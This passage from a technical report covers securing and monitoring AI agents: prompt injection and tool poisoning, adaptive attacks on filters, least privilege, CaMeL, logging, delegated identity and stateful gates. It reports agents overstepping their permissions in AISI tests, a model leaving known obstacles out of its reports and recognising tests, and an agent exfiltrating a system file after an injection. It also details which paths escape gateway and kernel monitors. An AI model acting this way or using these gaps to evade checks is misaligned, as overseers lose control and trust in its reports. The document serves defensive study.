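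OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, a report on the model's risks and test results, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it will behave in real use.

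Even an undetectable test would cover only the combination of model, instructions, tools, data and permissions that the testers chose. With 20 optional tools, there are more than a million possible sets of tools, even before varying the data or instructions. Testers can try only a few combinations, and the company may later use one they didn't test. For example, six months after the test, it might connect the mail agent to the payroll system and let it read attachments as well as emails. The earlier test would provide little evidence of what a hostile attachment could make the agent do with payroll.

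Vulnerabilities that look harmless alone can also be dangerous together. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. But when CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, the full attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

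Changing the model also makes old test results unreliable, even if the environment stays the same. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. An organisation therefore needs to repeat its tests when it switches to a newer model.

### Prompt injection

In AISI's tests, the agents overstepped with no attacker involved. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or shared document and relies on the agent to follow them as if they came from its operator. In *Agentao*, a harness design, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) also warn of "tool poisoning", where the attacker hides the instructions in a tool's description.

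A conventional database can accept a command and a customer's name separately, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of text. Training can make it more likely to follow the operator's instructions over instructions in an email, but cannot guarantee that it will.

Many developers add filters that try to recognise hostile text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

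A filter's score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor estimate of q. Even a filter that stopped 95% of attempts would probably let through at least one of a determined attacker's 20 independent attempts. Filters may still be worth having against careless attackers, but the agent's access has to be safe even when a filter fails.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Access limits apply whether or not the agent obeys. The most basic is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. Those needs can change with each task, so its access should ideally change too. When the mail agent answers a customer, the harness could give it a credential that opens only that customer's record and expires after ten minutes. A successful injection could then expose that customer's orders but not the whole table.

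A default-deny tool policy applies the same idea to actions. The harness refuses every tool call unless a rule explicitly allows it. If it instead allowed everything except a list of forbidden calls, whoever wrote the list would have to think of every harmful call in advance. Saltzer and Schroeder had already recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If someone forgets to permit a harmless call, the task fails and a user complains, whereas a failure to forbid a harmful call may go unnoticed until the damage is done.

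*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested such a limit on a benchmark with 97 tasks, in settings such as email and banking, and 629 tests in which an attacker tries to hijack the agent. The model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted material, and the harness withholds the rest. This defence cut the attackers' success rate to 7.5%. It worked well because many tasks only required reading, while the attacks required an action such as sending an email.

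In the same experiment, least privilege could not help in 17% of the test cases, because the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The mail agent has this problem because it needs to read orders and send email, which is all an attacker needs to steal orders. The defence also fails when the agent cannot know at the start which tools it will need. The experiment used 2024 models and attacks that did not adapt to the defence, so 7.5% is probably too optimistic for a determined attacker today.

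Network isolation limits which machines the agent can connect to. It partly worked in AISI's July test, because no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, but the unsanctioned actions went through the internet access that AISI had deliberately granted. Cutting that access entirely would have kept the agents from downloading the tools they needed, so AISI is building finer controls. These might, for example, let an agent download from a software library but not post messages on a public site.

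A sandbox also has to be as isolated as its operator believes it is. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, a misconfiguration gave Claude access to the open internet although its instructions said it had none. The operator can easily check for this before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

Newer agents may be able to take over a network that last year's agents could not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a hardened simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an important Windows protection was also off, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting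 position than AISI intended.

The network had automated protection software but no security team, so the test provides little evidence of what monitoring would have added. Monitoring may have added a lot, because the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, plenty of time for defenders to respond if they had noticed the intrusion early. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

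### How CaMeL separates untrusted text from authority

When a task and an attack need the same tools, the harness has to control how the agent uses them. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, does this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*).

Suppose the company's standing instruction is to send customers their orders for whatever period they ask about. CaMeL would handle an incoming email like this:

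1. A planning model reads the company's instruction but not the email. It writes a short program: find the sender's record, get the dates she wants, fetch her orders for those dates and send them to her.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools, and the program accepts only a start date and an end date from it.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It labels each value with where the value came from and who may see it. If the program computes a new value from old ones, the new value inherits their labels.
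4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against rules that a person has written in code. One rule might say that order records may go only to the address in that customer's own record. If a call breaks the rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks a person.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to export the whole customer table, that instruction never reaches the planning model, so the program has no export step. The instruction may well corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return two dates. At worst, the customer gets her orders for the wrong months.

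The labels matter because an attacker can do harm without adding any steps. If the program took the recipient's address from the email, an attacker could substitute his own address without changing the plan. The interpreter would stop the message because the labels would mark the address as coming from untrusted text and the file as containing private records.

CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with what its designers call provable security, according to the revised version of their paper. An undefended agent completed 84%, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one in twelve. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent with access to customer records.

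CaMeL's provable guarantee holds only if the interpreter is correct and the rules forbid the right things. Someone in the company has to write those rules and keep them up to date, and rules that send too many calls to a person bring back the problem of careless approvals. CaMeL also doesn't stop an attacker from making the quarantined model write a false summary. Some information can still leak through the program's behaviour, as when the choice between "Hello" and "Dear" revealed a customer's debt in the earlier example.

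CaMeL reduces performance more when the agent cannot plan ahead. If a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks, the planning model would have to read the email to write the program, which CaMeL forbids. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner had to write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan by changing what was on the screen.

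CaMeL's code was released so that others could reproduce the results, not as a supported product, so a company that wants this protection has substantial engineering to do. Agentao borrows the broader idea of separating proposals from the authority to carry them out. The model proposes an action, and the host application decides whether to allow it. Jin and colleagues also make their code public, but they say plainly that the system offers no formal safety guarantees.

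### Avoiding three capabilities in one agent

Organisations that can't rebuild their agents around CaMeL can use a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these capabilities in one session: reading untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating outside. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

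The reasoning is that data theft by prompt injection needs all three. The attacker has to get instructions in, the agent has to have something worth stealing, and the data needs a way out. The mail agent has all three, so the company would have to give something up:

| Capability removed | What the mail agent can still do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Send out order histories that a clerk requests | A clerk has to read the customers' emails |
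| Private data | Answer general questions about delivery and returns | The agent cannot look up anyone's orders |
| Outside effects | Look up orders and draft a reply | A clerk has to check and send each reply |

The last option is probably the best for this company, since checking a draft takes less time than writing one. But the company would lose full automation, which may be why it bought the agent.

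Splitting the work between two agents helps avoid the loss only if the harness restricts what passes between them, as CaMeL does when it accepts only two dates. Suppose one agent reads the emails and writes summaries, and another reads the summaries, looks up orders and replies. Without such a restriction, the first agent can copy a hostile instruction into its summary, and the second agent then has all three capabilities. Within one session, the harness also has to track what the agent has already read, as some policy engines do.

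The rule addresses only prompt injection. In AISI's July test, the agents overstepped without any hostile text prompting them. AISI concluded that they did so to complete the task it had set. An agent that reads only trusted instructions but can reach private data and act externally would satisfy the rule and could still overstep in the same way.

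## System studies: recording actions, data access and identity

Prevention lets some harmful actions through, and a monitor can detect them only if they leave a trace in the records it reads. In the earlier loss example, a monitor had to detect about 81% of incidents to make up for weaker prevention. If a quarter of incidents leave no trace in those records, it can detect at most 75%, however good its detection rules are. The records also have to identify the agent responsible, or the operator won't know which one to stop.

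### One task, five records

Suppose Maria Ortiz, who works in a company's finance department, asks an agent to reconcile September's invoices with the payments received. The agent queries the payments database and starts a short Python program that matches payments to invoices. This program is a subprocess, meaning a program that another program starts. The agent then uploads the resulting spreadsheet to the company's outside accountant.

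Five parts of the company's systems can each record some of this: the harness, the database, the tool gateway, the identity provider and the kernel. The tool gateway is a server that checks requests between the harness and its tools. The identity provider issues credentials. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs have to go through it to open files, start other programs or connect to the network.

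| Record | What it shows in the invoice task | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Ortiz's request, the model's replies, and each tool call with its result | What the Python program did once it was running |
| Tool gateway log | The full text of every request that passed through the gateway | Any connection that the Python program opened by itself |
| Identity provider log | When the agent got its database credential, for whom and with what permissions | What the agent did with the credential |
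| Database log | The query and the account that ran it | Why the agent ran it and where the data went next |
| Kernel log | The start of the Python program, the files it opened and the addresses it contacted | The task, the tool call and usually the contents of the files |

The upload may appear in different logs depending on how the agent does it. If the agent calls a file-transfer tool, the harness log contains the destination, and so does the gateway log if the call passes through the gateway. If the Python program uploads the file itself, the harness log may record only that the agent ran the program, and the gateway log has no record of the upload. The kernel log would still show that the program opened the spreadsheet and then contacted an outside address.

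A more detailed harness log would not fix this, because the company could store every word the model produced and still not know where the Python program sent the file. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

### What a log record should contain

This invented record describes the upload, with enough detail to connect it to the other logs:

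| Field | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reconcile September invoices, job 2291 | To find every step of the same job |
| Agent instance | finance-agent-7 | To separate this agent from other copies |
| Model and configuration version | Model 4.2, instructions 12, tool set 5 | To check whether a recent change caused the behaviour |
| Responsible person | m.ortiz | To know who can explain or stop the task |
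| Credential and scope | Token 5531; may write to the accountant's folder | To see what else the agent could have done |
| Tool and arguments | upload_file, september.xlsx | To know exactly what the agent requested |
| Data object and sensitivity | september.xlsx, fingerprint 9f2c, confidential | To identify the file and judge the harm |
| Destination | files.accountant.example | To know who now has a copy |
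| Result | Accepted, 2.1 MB | To separate attempts from completed actions |
| Approval | m.ortiz approved this file and destination at 10:02:11 | To check that the approval covered this action |
| Parent step | Step 14, ran match.py | To trace the file back to the database query |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 10:02:15 UTC | To put the steps in order and measure delays |

The parent step is easy to leave out, but without it the investigator has to guess from timestamps which query supplied the data. The sensitivity label is harder to provide, because the harness cannot detect on its own that a new spreadsheet is confidential. The harness could copy the label from the database table, much as CaMeL makes new values inherit the labels of old ones.

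Existing logs often lack some of these fields. A draft on audit architecture from the IETF, the body that writes many internet standards, describes logs that record isolated events but do not consistently show who delegated a task, what the user intended or how permissions changed.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes a shorter minimum for logs. Each log should identify the agent, the person or system it acts for, the tool or resource, and the requested action with the decision on it. It should also include the time, a number that links related records, any risk assessment that affected the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. An organisation needs the revocation entries to measure its containment time. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a new version, which is still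 unfinished.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A record could therefore meet the draft's minimum by showing that an agent had permission to upload a file, without identifying the file or its destination.

### Comparing records from different writers

Zhao considers a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent logs its actions, an authorization server logs approvals, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

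For one email, the recipient and the attachment's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) match in all three records. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, before the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, so the email complied with the policy.

For another, the agent's log shows that the user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server has no matching approval. The missing approval disproves the firm's claim if the server's log is complete. The user may have clicked, but only the agent's interface recorded it. Kasselman and colleagues similarly require an authorization server to back up any confirmation a user gives inside the agent's interface.

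The gateway also shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The agent's log has a valid digital signature, but the signature covers only the entries that are there, so it can't show whether one is missing.

Zhao proves a general version of this. Two histories can have identical records even if every action followed the policy in one and the agent also took an unrecorded forbidden action in the other. Any rule for judging the records gives the same result for both, so it can never safely confirm that every action complied. Confirmation needs an independent record in which the forbidden action would have appeared. The proof assumes that the independent systems record accurately, which an operator would have to check.

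### Whose name is on the action

The extra email is hard to explain partly because more than one party may have used the account. Organisations can give an agent access in three main ways, which differ greatly in what the logs can show.

When an agent acts under a user's login, the database log doesn't show which of them acted, as with the clerk's login in the email example. In the invoice task, the agent could also reach everything Ortiz can. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that agents often impersonate users in ways that outside services can't detect, for example by operating a website through a browser.

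An agent may instead use a shared service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. If five agents and a nightly backup all use one account, the database log shows only that account's name. Timestamps may narrow the search, but two agents may be running at the same time. Revoking the account to contain one agent also stops the other four and the backup.

*AI Identity* (2026) concludes that reusing a user's token and issuing broad, permanent keys both destroy accountability. Kasselman and colleagues' draft advises against permanent keys because anyone with a copy can use them. Separate accounts alone don't solve this, since agents can share them too. In the AISI test described above, later agents used accounts that another agent had publicised. The draft therefore requires a cryptographic link between each credential and its agent, and recommends that credentials expire quickly.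 The agent can then prove that it holds a secret key, and a copied credential is useless without that key.

The most informative arrangement gives the agent its own credential and delegates a user's authority to it. RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, supports this. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes how a company can use it. In the invoice task, the exchange would go like this:

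1. Ortiz signs in and lets the agent act for her. The identity provider issues a token that names her and is meant for this agent.
2. The agent sends that token back to the identity provider with its own credential, and asks for a token that works at the payments gateway.
3. The identity provider checks both and issues a new signed token that names Ortiz and the agent.
4. The agent presents the new token to the gateway, which verifies the signature and logs both names.

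The main contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "sub": "m.ortiz",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-agent-7" },
  "aud": "payments-gateway",
  "scope": "payments:read"
}
```

In the token, "sub" identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, "act" identifies the agent, "aud" identifies the service that should accept it, and "scope" lists the permissions. The agent cannot change these values without invalidating the signature.

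In step 3, the identity provider must check that Ortiz's original token was meant for this agent. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, the most common configuration mistake is to check that the token was meant for the gateway instead.

Systems also differ in where they put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues use the "client_id" field, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* mentions "azp" as an alternative to "act". A company that combines logs from several products has to translate between these fields, or a search for one agent may miss some of its actions.

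### When an agent delegates to another agent

Suppose the finance agent starts a second agent to handle the upload. Another exchange can add that agent to the token:

```
{
  "sub": "m.ortiz",
  "act": {
    "sub": "upload-agent-3",
    "act": { "sub": "finance-agent-7" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent that delegated to it. An investigator can then trace the upload back to Ortiz, but only if the upload agent requests its own token. If the finance agent passes on its own token instead, the log still identifies the finance agent. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another.

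Recording the chain also does not limit what each agent can do. The upload agent only needs to write to one folder, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that the standard does not make the surrounding systems narrow permissions at each step. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent may even receive broader permissions than an intermediary in the chain had. That paper proposes an alternative that limits each agent's permissions to a subset of its delegator's.

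*Bounded Agents* adds that a token cannot forbid a dangerous combination of permitted actions, such as reading confidential documents and then emailing them to outsiders. A gate has to block such combinations separately.

*HDP* (2026) proposes keeping the whole delegation history in one token, which services can verify without contacting an authorization server. That would help when the server is unreachable, but a service that only checks tokens offline would not detect revocations. Quick containment would therefore need short expiry times or another way to announce revocations.

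### A deployed example at Microsoft

Microsoft has added agent identities to the logs of Entra ID, its service for managing accounts and sign-ins. An "agentType" field shows whether an event involves an agent and distinguishes between blueprints (templates for creating agents), running instances, and user accounts that belong to agents. A "blueprintId" field links each instance to its blueprint, so if a faulty blueprint makes one agent misbehave, a company can look for the others made from it.

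Finding all agent activity requires checking several event types and logs. The audit logs record events involving blueprints as application events, those involving agent instances as service events, and those involving agents' user accounts as user events. Agent sign-ins may be spread across all four of Entra's sign-in logs, which cover interactive users, non-interactive users and two kinds of software identity.

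Monitoring rules that predate these changes may miss the agents. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules and alerts do not recognise the new agentType values. A script that downloads the audit logs also has to request two of the values explicitly, including the one for agents' user accounts.

Once a company has made these changes, the logs can show that the finance agent signed in to the payments system. The company still needs the database log to see which payments the agent read.

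### How much runtime controls can check

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tested whether a company with a gateway and a harness log can observe everything its agents do. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, such as a tool call over the network, a direct connection to a website, or a job that a scheduler runs later. They then worked out which paths a control could check from each of several positions.

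To test these predictions, they ran 15 actions on each setup, using real agent harnesses and existing controls. Seven actions were tool calls, and the other eight included writing files, starting processes and opening direct connections. They replayed a fixed sequence without a language model, so every run attempted the same actions. They then compared the control's log with a separate kernel sensor's record of what happened. Before each run, they checked that the control was working by sending an action it had to refuse.

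| Position of the control | Paths it should always check, out of 15 | Result for the 15 test actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for network tool calls only | 1 | Checked only the network tool calls |
| Gateway for all tool calls, with direct connections blocked | 3 | Checked the 7 tool calls; the block stopped 2 direct connections |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | Checked the 7 tool calls and none of the other 8 actions |
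| Kernel | 13 | Checked 7 of the other 8 actions and none of the tool calls |

The kernel control tested, ActPlane, performed much worse than a control in the kernel could. A kernel program has to attach to each type of event it checks, and ActPlane did not cover the tool calls or one type of network message. A company therefore can't assume that a kernel product covers every path that passes through the kernel.

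These results support combining controls. The harness and gateway missed eight actions, and ActPlane checked seven of those in its own run. Together they would probably have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not test this combination. Adding another gateway would help less, because they found that five of the 15 paths avoid every position above the kernel, including background processes that keep running after a tool call ends.

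The numbers do not measure what share of an agent's activity a control would check in practice. A gateway would cover most of an agent's work if the agent acted almost entirely through tool calls, but the agent might instead work mainly through programs it writes itself. The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 are untested. An action counts as "checked" if the control was able to evaluate it, even if the control's decision was wrong.

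For the invoice agent, the easiest improvement is probably to block direct connections from the machine where the Python program runs. The agent would then have to upload the file through a tool that the gateway can check and log.

### Linking model traffic to kernel events

Kernel logs have a different weakness in that they do not show why an action happened. An entry might show that Python opened a spreadsheet, but not that a model instructed it to, or what task the model was doing. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that connects logged actions to the model's instructions and task.

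AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets operators run small, verified programs inside the kernel. One of its programs reads the traffic between the agent and the model at the point where the encryption software holds it unencrypted. Another records the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. Neither program requires changes to the agent.

AgentSight then links a model's reply to later events by three kinds of evidence:

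- Family: the agent, or a program it started, caused the event.
- Timing: the event came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Content: a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

In the invoice task, the model's reply might contain the command to run match.py. If the kernel records a program of that name starting 50 milliseconds later as a child of the harness, all three kinds of evidence agree. If the program opens a connection ten minutes later, the timing no longer helps, but AgentSight can still trace the program back to the agent. A job the agent gives the system's scheduler would be harder to link to the agent, because the scheduler starts it later and outside the agent's process tree.

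Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a prompt injection. They asked a coding agent to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command, reading a system file that contained account names and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37. A second language model then judged that the actions did not fit the agent's task. The test covered only one attack, so it shows that the linking can work but not how often it does.

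AgentSight added little running time. It slowed the agent by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% on three coding tasks, an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without it, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Sysdig's ratio of about seven processes per logged action is a vendor's claim about its own product, and Help Net Security's article does not give the number or type of tasks behind it. The ratio could vary widely between tasks, since compiling a program starts far more processes than reading a file.

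### Records that the agent cannot rewrite

An agent that can run commands may be able to edit a log on its own machine. A simple protection is to send each entry immediately to a separate storage system, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent should have no credential for that system.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry contains a hash computed from its own content, its number and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 50, its stored hash no longer matches its content, and the link from entry 51 no longer matches either. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to storage outside that administrator's control.

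Neither measure helps if the log was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a harness and then made the harness falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's integrity check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a design for tamper-evident agent logs, acknowledges this limit and does not claim that every event will reach the log.

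A harness can also unintentionally omit events from its records. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some model replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made a single change in each of 115 records and asked language models and people to identify the altered ones. The best model caught 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. The people, judging by majority vote, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

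Comparing the log with an independent one worked far better. The experiment's sandbox kept its own log of the traffic between the harness and the model, and of the processes that ran. By comparing the two logs, Dai and colleagues caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. They had fixed their rules before creating these records, so they could not have tuned the rules to the results.

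Few organisations will get this protection by default. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the log. A company that wants a second record has to collect it elsewhere, for example at a gateway or in the kernel. Even then, the record can prove that the model's output included a claim to have checked an invoice, but not that the claim was true.

### Volume, cost and privacy

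Detailed logs can become very large. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, as in the false-alarm example, and each record takes up 2 kilobytes, the logs grow by 730 gigabytes a year. If the company also keeps the full prompts and results, at 200 kilobytes per action, the total is 73 terabytes. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a year of records would cost about $15 a month for the short version and $1,460 for the full one. Making the logs searchable and paying people to investigate them would usually cost much more.

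Kernel events add to the volume. Zheng and colleagues monitored six coding agents, which produced 3,153 events even after merging. Merging cut the number of events by a factor of 14 in the prompt injection test, so a company could keep the raw events for a few weeks and the merged ones for longer. But if an incident is discovered after the raw events are deleted, the merged log may lack an event needed to explain it.

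Privacy is probably a stronger reason than storage cost to limit what the company keeps. A system like AgentSight reads everything an agent exchanges with its model, which could include customers' bank details or an employee's remarks about a colleague. Logs may also contain working credentials. Kasselman and colleagues recommend recording a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, because someone who finds a token in a log could use it.

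The company can also delete sensitive content without destroying the evidence of what happened. In *aiAuthZ*, the log stores encrypted content and erases it after a set period, but keeps the content's hashes and the decision on each action. The hash chain can still be verified because it covers those hashes, not the content itself.

After the erasure, the company could still prove that the finance agent uploaded a particular file to the accountant, but it could no longer see whose payments were in the file unless another copy existed. That loss may be acceptable for harm that people notice within days, but not for slow harm such as the biased hiring described earlier. The retention period should therefore depend on how long people take to notice each kind of harm, as well as on any legal minimum.

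## Experiments on detection: rules, baselines and model reviewers

Even a complete record of an agent's actions doesn't show which ones are harmful. To find the harmful ones, a company can write rules about what the agent may do and in what order, compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline, or have a second model review its actions. Published detection rates for these methods range from 19% to 100%, largely because the tests count different things as harmful.

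### Rules over sequences

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with an agent that works on a command line. The agent may read the company's server inventory but may not send it outside. It may also upload a status report to an outside website. It then runs three commands:

1. It uploads report.txt, which contains nothing sensitive.
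2. It copies the inventory into report.txt.
3. It uploads report.txt again.

The first and third commands are identical, so a check that evaluates one command at a time must allow both or block both. A stateful policy can distinguish them because it tracks what has already happened.

Tether does this by labelling files. At the start, the inventory is labelled Sensitive and the report Public, and the policy allows uploads of Public files only. Copying a file passes its label to the copy, so the report becomes Sensitive at step 2 and Tether blocks step 3. If the agent had first moved the inventory through five temporary files, the label would have passed to each one.

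The agent's memory also has a label. After the agent reads a Sensitive file, Tether treats anything the agent writes as possibly containing that file's contents.

### The difficulty with shell commands

These rules are easy to apply to a tool call that names its file and destination, but much harder to apply to a shell command such as "python match.py", which doesn't show which files the program will open or where it will send them. Running the program would reveal this, but by then it may already have sent the data.

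Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system:

1. The command runs, but any changes it makes to files stay in the disposable layer.
2. Tether records the program's requests to the kernel, and a local proxy holds its outgoing network requests.
3. Tether translates what it observed into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
4. If the policy allows those actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

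Sistla and colleagues call Tether a monitor, but in the terms used here it is a gate.

The translation is deliberately conservative. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if it didn't. Like the stricter rules that Schneider described, this assumption blocks some harmless runs.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that data labelled Secret never reaches an outside host, however many actions the agent takes. They wrote the policy and proofs in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs automatically.

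However, the proofs are about the translated actions, so they guarantee nothing if Tether translates a command wrongly, as happened in early versions. Sistla and colleagues had another AI agent try to get past the first version, and it succeeded in 40% of its attempts. One gap was that Tether did not follow hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the success rate was zero, though on only ten tasks.

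In the main test, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. Another 17 involved reading secret files, for example in a search across the whole disk.

These are strong results, but Tether will probably do worse in ordinary use. The 344 attacks were only those in which it could follow every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block entirely but cannot yet follow in detail. Blocking every database query would make the invoice agent useless. They also left out attacks that only someone who understood the content could recognise, such as harmful code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. They say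 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other require this kind of judgement. They refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it may fit those tasks better than new ones.

### What a rule needs to see

Runtime verification is the checking of a running system against a formal specification. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) applies it to an agent that responds to system failures, using two separate checks. One allows a repair only if someone approved it within the last six recorded steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. It also blocks reports that the application has marked as secret. The other reads each report's text and destination.

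Ferrando tested seven scripted sequences containing six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. Each check alone let two unsafe requests through. Together, the checks stopped all six and blocked no safe ones. The test shows that the checks complement each other, but it doesn't measure how well they would control a real agent, because no language model chose the actions.

The paper also proves that no unsafe action can take effect if four conditions hold:

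- Every action passes through a gate.
- The gate decides on one action at a time, knowing what has already taken effect.
- The gate rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, reliably blocks the action.

The second condition is easy to violate by accident. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $1,000 in total and requests two payments of $600 at the same time. If the gate checks both before either has gone through, it will allow both.

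A gate also needs enough information to apply its rule. In another of Ferrando's tests, the agent had approval to report on one incident but tried to report on a different one. The gate blocked the report when it had the incident numbers. Without them, it let the report through because the history looked the same as for a properly approved report. When the gate had no information about approvals, it blocked both of the legitimate reports in the test. The task and approval fields in a log record can therefore determine whether a rule works, as well as help investigators afterwards.

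### Baselines and drift

A baseline can reveal problems that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring framework developed at the bank Barclays that relies partly on a baseline.

MI9 counts how often an agent takes each type of action, and compares recent behaviour with the baseline using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write pᵢ for an action's share in the baseline, qᵢ for its recent share and mᵢ for the average of the two. The score is then:

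½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common.

Suppose the invoice agent's normal actions are 70% database reads, 20% file writes and 10% uploads. One week they are 40% reads, 20% writes and 40% uploads, which gives a score of about 0.10. Whether that triggers an alert depends on the threshold, which MI9 adjusts based on how much the agent's behaviour has varied.

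New agents cause false alarms because their first few actions may not be typical. An agent that makes uploads 10% of the time has about a 7% chance of making at least three in its first ten actions. If those ten actions are five reads, two writes and three uploads, the score is about 0.05, half that of the real change above, although the agent has not changed.

Changed tasks can also cause false alarms. If Ortiz asks the invoice agent to send year-end statements to 300 suppliers, a monitor may flag the sharp rise in uploads even though she requested them. MI9 therefore keeps a separate baseline for each goal. But this leaves less data for each baseline, and a new goal has no history. MI9 can borrow a baseline from a similar goal or use cautious thresholds until it has more data. It also checks whether an agent's behaviour fits its declared goal, because otherwise the agent could avoid an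 alert by declaring a new one.

Some seriously harmful actions barely change the score. If an agent has made 100 uploads in 1,000 actions and then uploads the whole customer table, the share of uploads rises only from 10.0% to 10.1%. Baselines are better suited to gradual changes, such as a trading agent taking steadily larger risks. Even then, if the company keeps updating the baseline with recent behaviour, a slow enough change will look normal. MI9 sensibly treats drift as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that the agent has broken a rule.

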